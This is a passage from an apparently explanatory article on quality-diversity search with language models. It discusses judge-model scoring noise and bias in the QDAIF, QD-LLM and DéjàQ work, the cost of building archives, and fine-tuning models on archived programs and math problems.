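The replacement rule favours stories that score too high by chance. Suppose ten equally good stories reach the same cell and the judge's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The archive keeps the story with the highest score, which on average is 0.15 too high. With a hundred stories, it is 0.25 too high, and a slightly better story that arrives later will probably not replace the one already there. Guo and colleagues reduce this problem by using the median of three evaluations and regularly rechecking a tenth of the elites.

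Repeated scoring doesn't remove a mistake the judge makes every time. Bradley and colleagues found that the judge's quality scores matched human ratings less well at the top of the range, between 0.995 and 1. They suspect that some texts contained phrasing that the judge rated highly but people didn't. Keeping the best of each kind doesn't prevent this, because the search still selects the highest-scoring text in each cell.

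Errors about kind matter too, because a funny story that the judge mislabels as eerie can replace a real eerie story with a lower score. In the human study, readers agreed with the judge model about the kind of QDAIF's texts 83% of the time and with each other 80% of the time, so part of the disagreement reflects kinds that are hard to tell apart.

### The cost of an archive

These searches collect varied answers in an archive but leave the model unchanged. An archive of stories about a spy and a politician doesn't help a user who asks for a story about a beekeeper, and the model will answer that request as repetitively as before. Software could run a new search for each request, but users would have to wait and pay for it. Guo and colleagues estimate that 500 evaluations cost about $10 and take 20 minutes. These estimates seem too low. They count 590 calls to the model, but 35% of their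 mutations need nine calls each, which comes to more than 1,500 calls.

A single search that takes a lot of compute can be worthwhile for a problem many people share, such as finding a faster algorithm, but it is harder to justify for writing a bedtime story.

### Training a model on its archive

Supervised fine-tuning on an archive could transfer its variety to a model. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B on 500 programs from QD-LLM's archive and, separately, on 500 from QDAIF's. The model trained on QD-LLM's programs solved 68.2% of the held-out problems, and the one trained on QDAIF's solved 63.0%. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of QD-LLM's programs, although the sets may also have differed in how many programs worked. They did not measure whether the trained models wrote more varied programs.

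*DéjàQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on an archive of mathematics problems that changes during training. The archive has a cell for each problem setting, such as professional, economic or recreational. Each problem's score is its learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving it. The score is highest, at 0.25, when the model solves the problem half the time. While GRPO trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on problems from the archive, the same model rewrites problems to fill weak cells. This worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning and better than selecting learnable problems without rewriting them. The paper also describes SPARQ, a 2025 method that builds such a set of problems once and then uses supervised fine-tuning. SPARQ brought strong gains on unfamiliar types of problem but limited gains on familiar ones.

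*DéjàQ* also shows how much depends on the descriptor. In one example, the model rewrites a problem about fog covering a city as one about a scientific experiment. The new problem belongs in a different cell, but the numbers, calculation and answer (2,048 minutes) are the same. Other rewrites do change the mathematics, but the grid doesn't measure that difference. The method also varies only the problems. The model is still rewarded for a correct answer, so it has no incentive to solve one problem in several ways.
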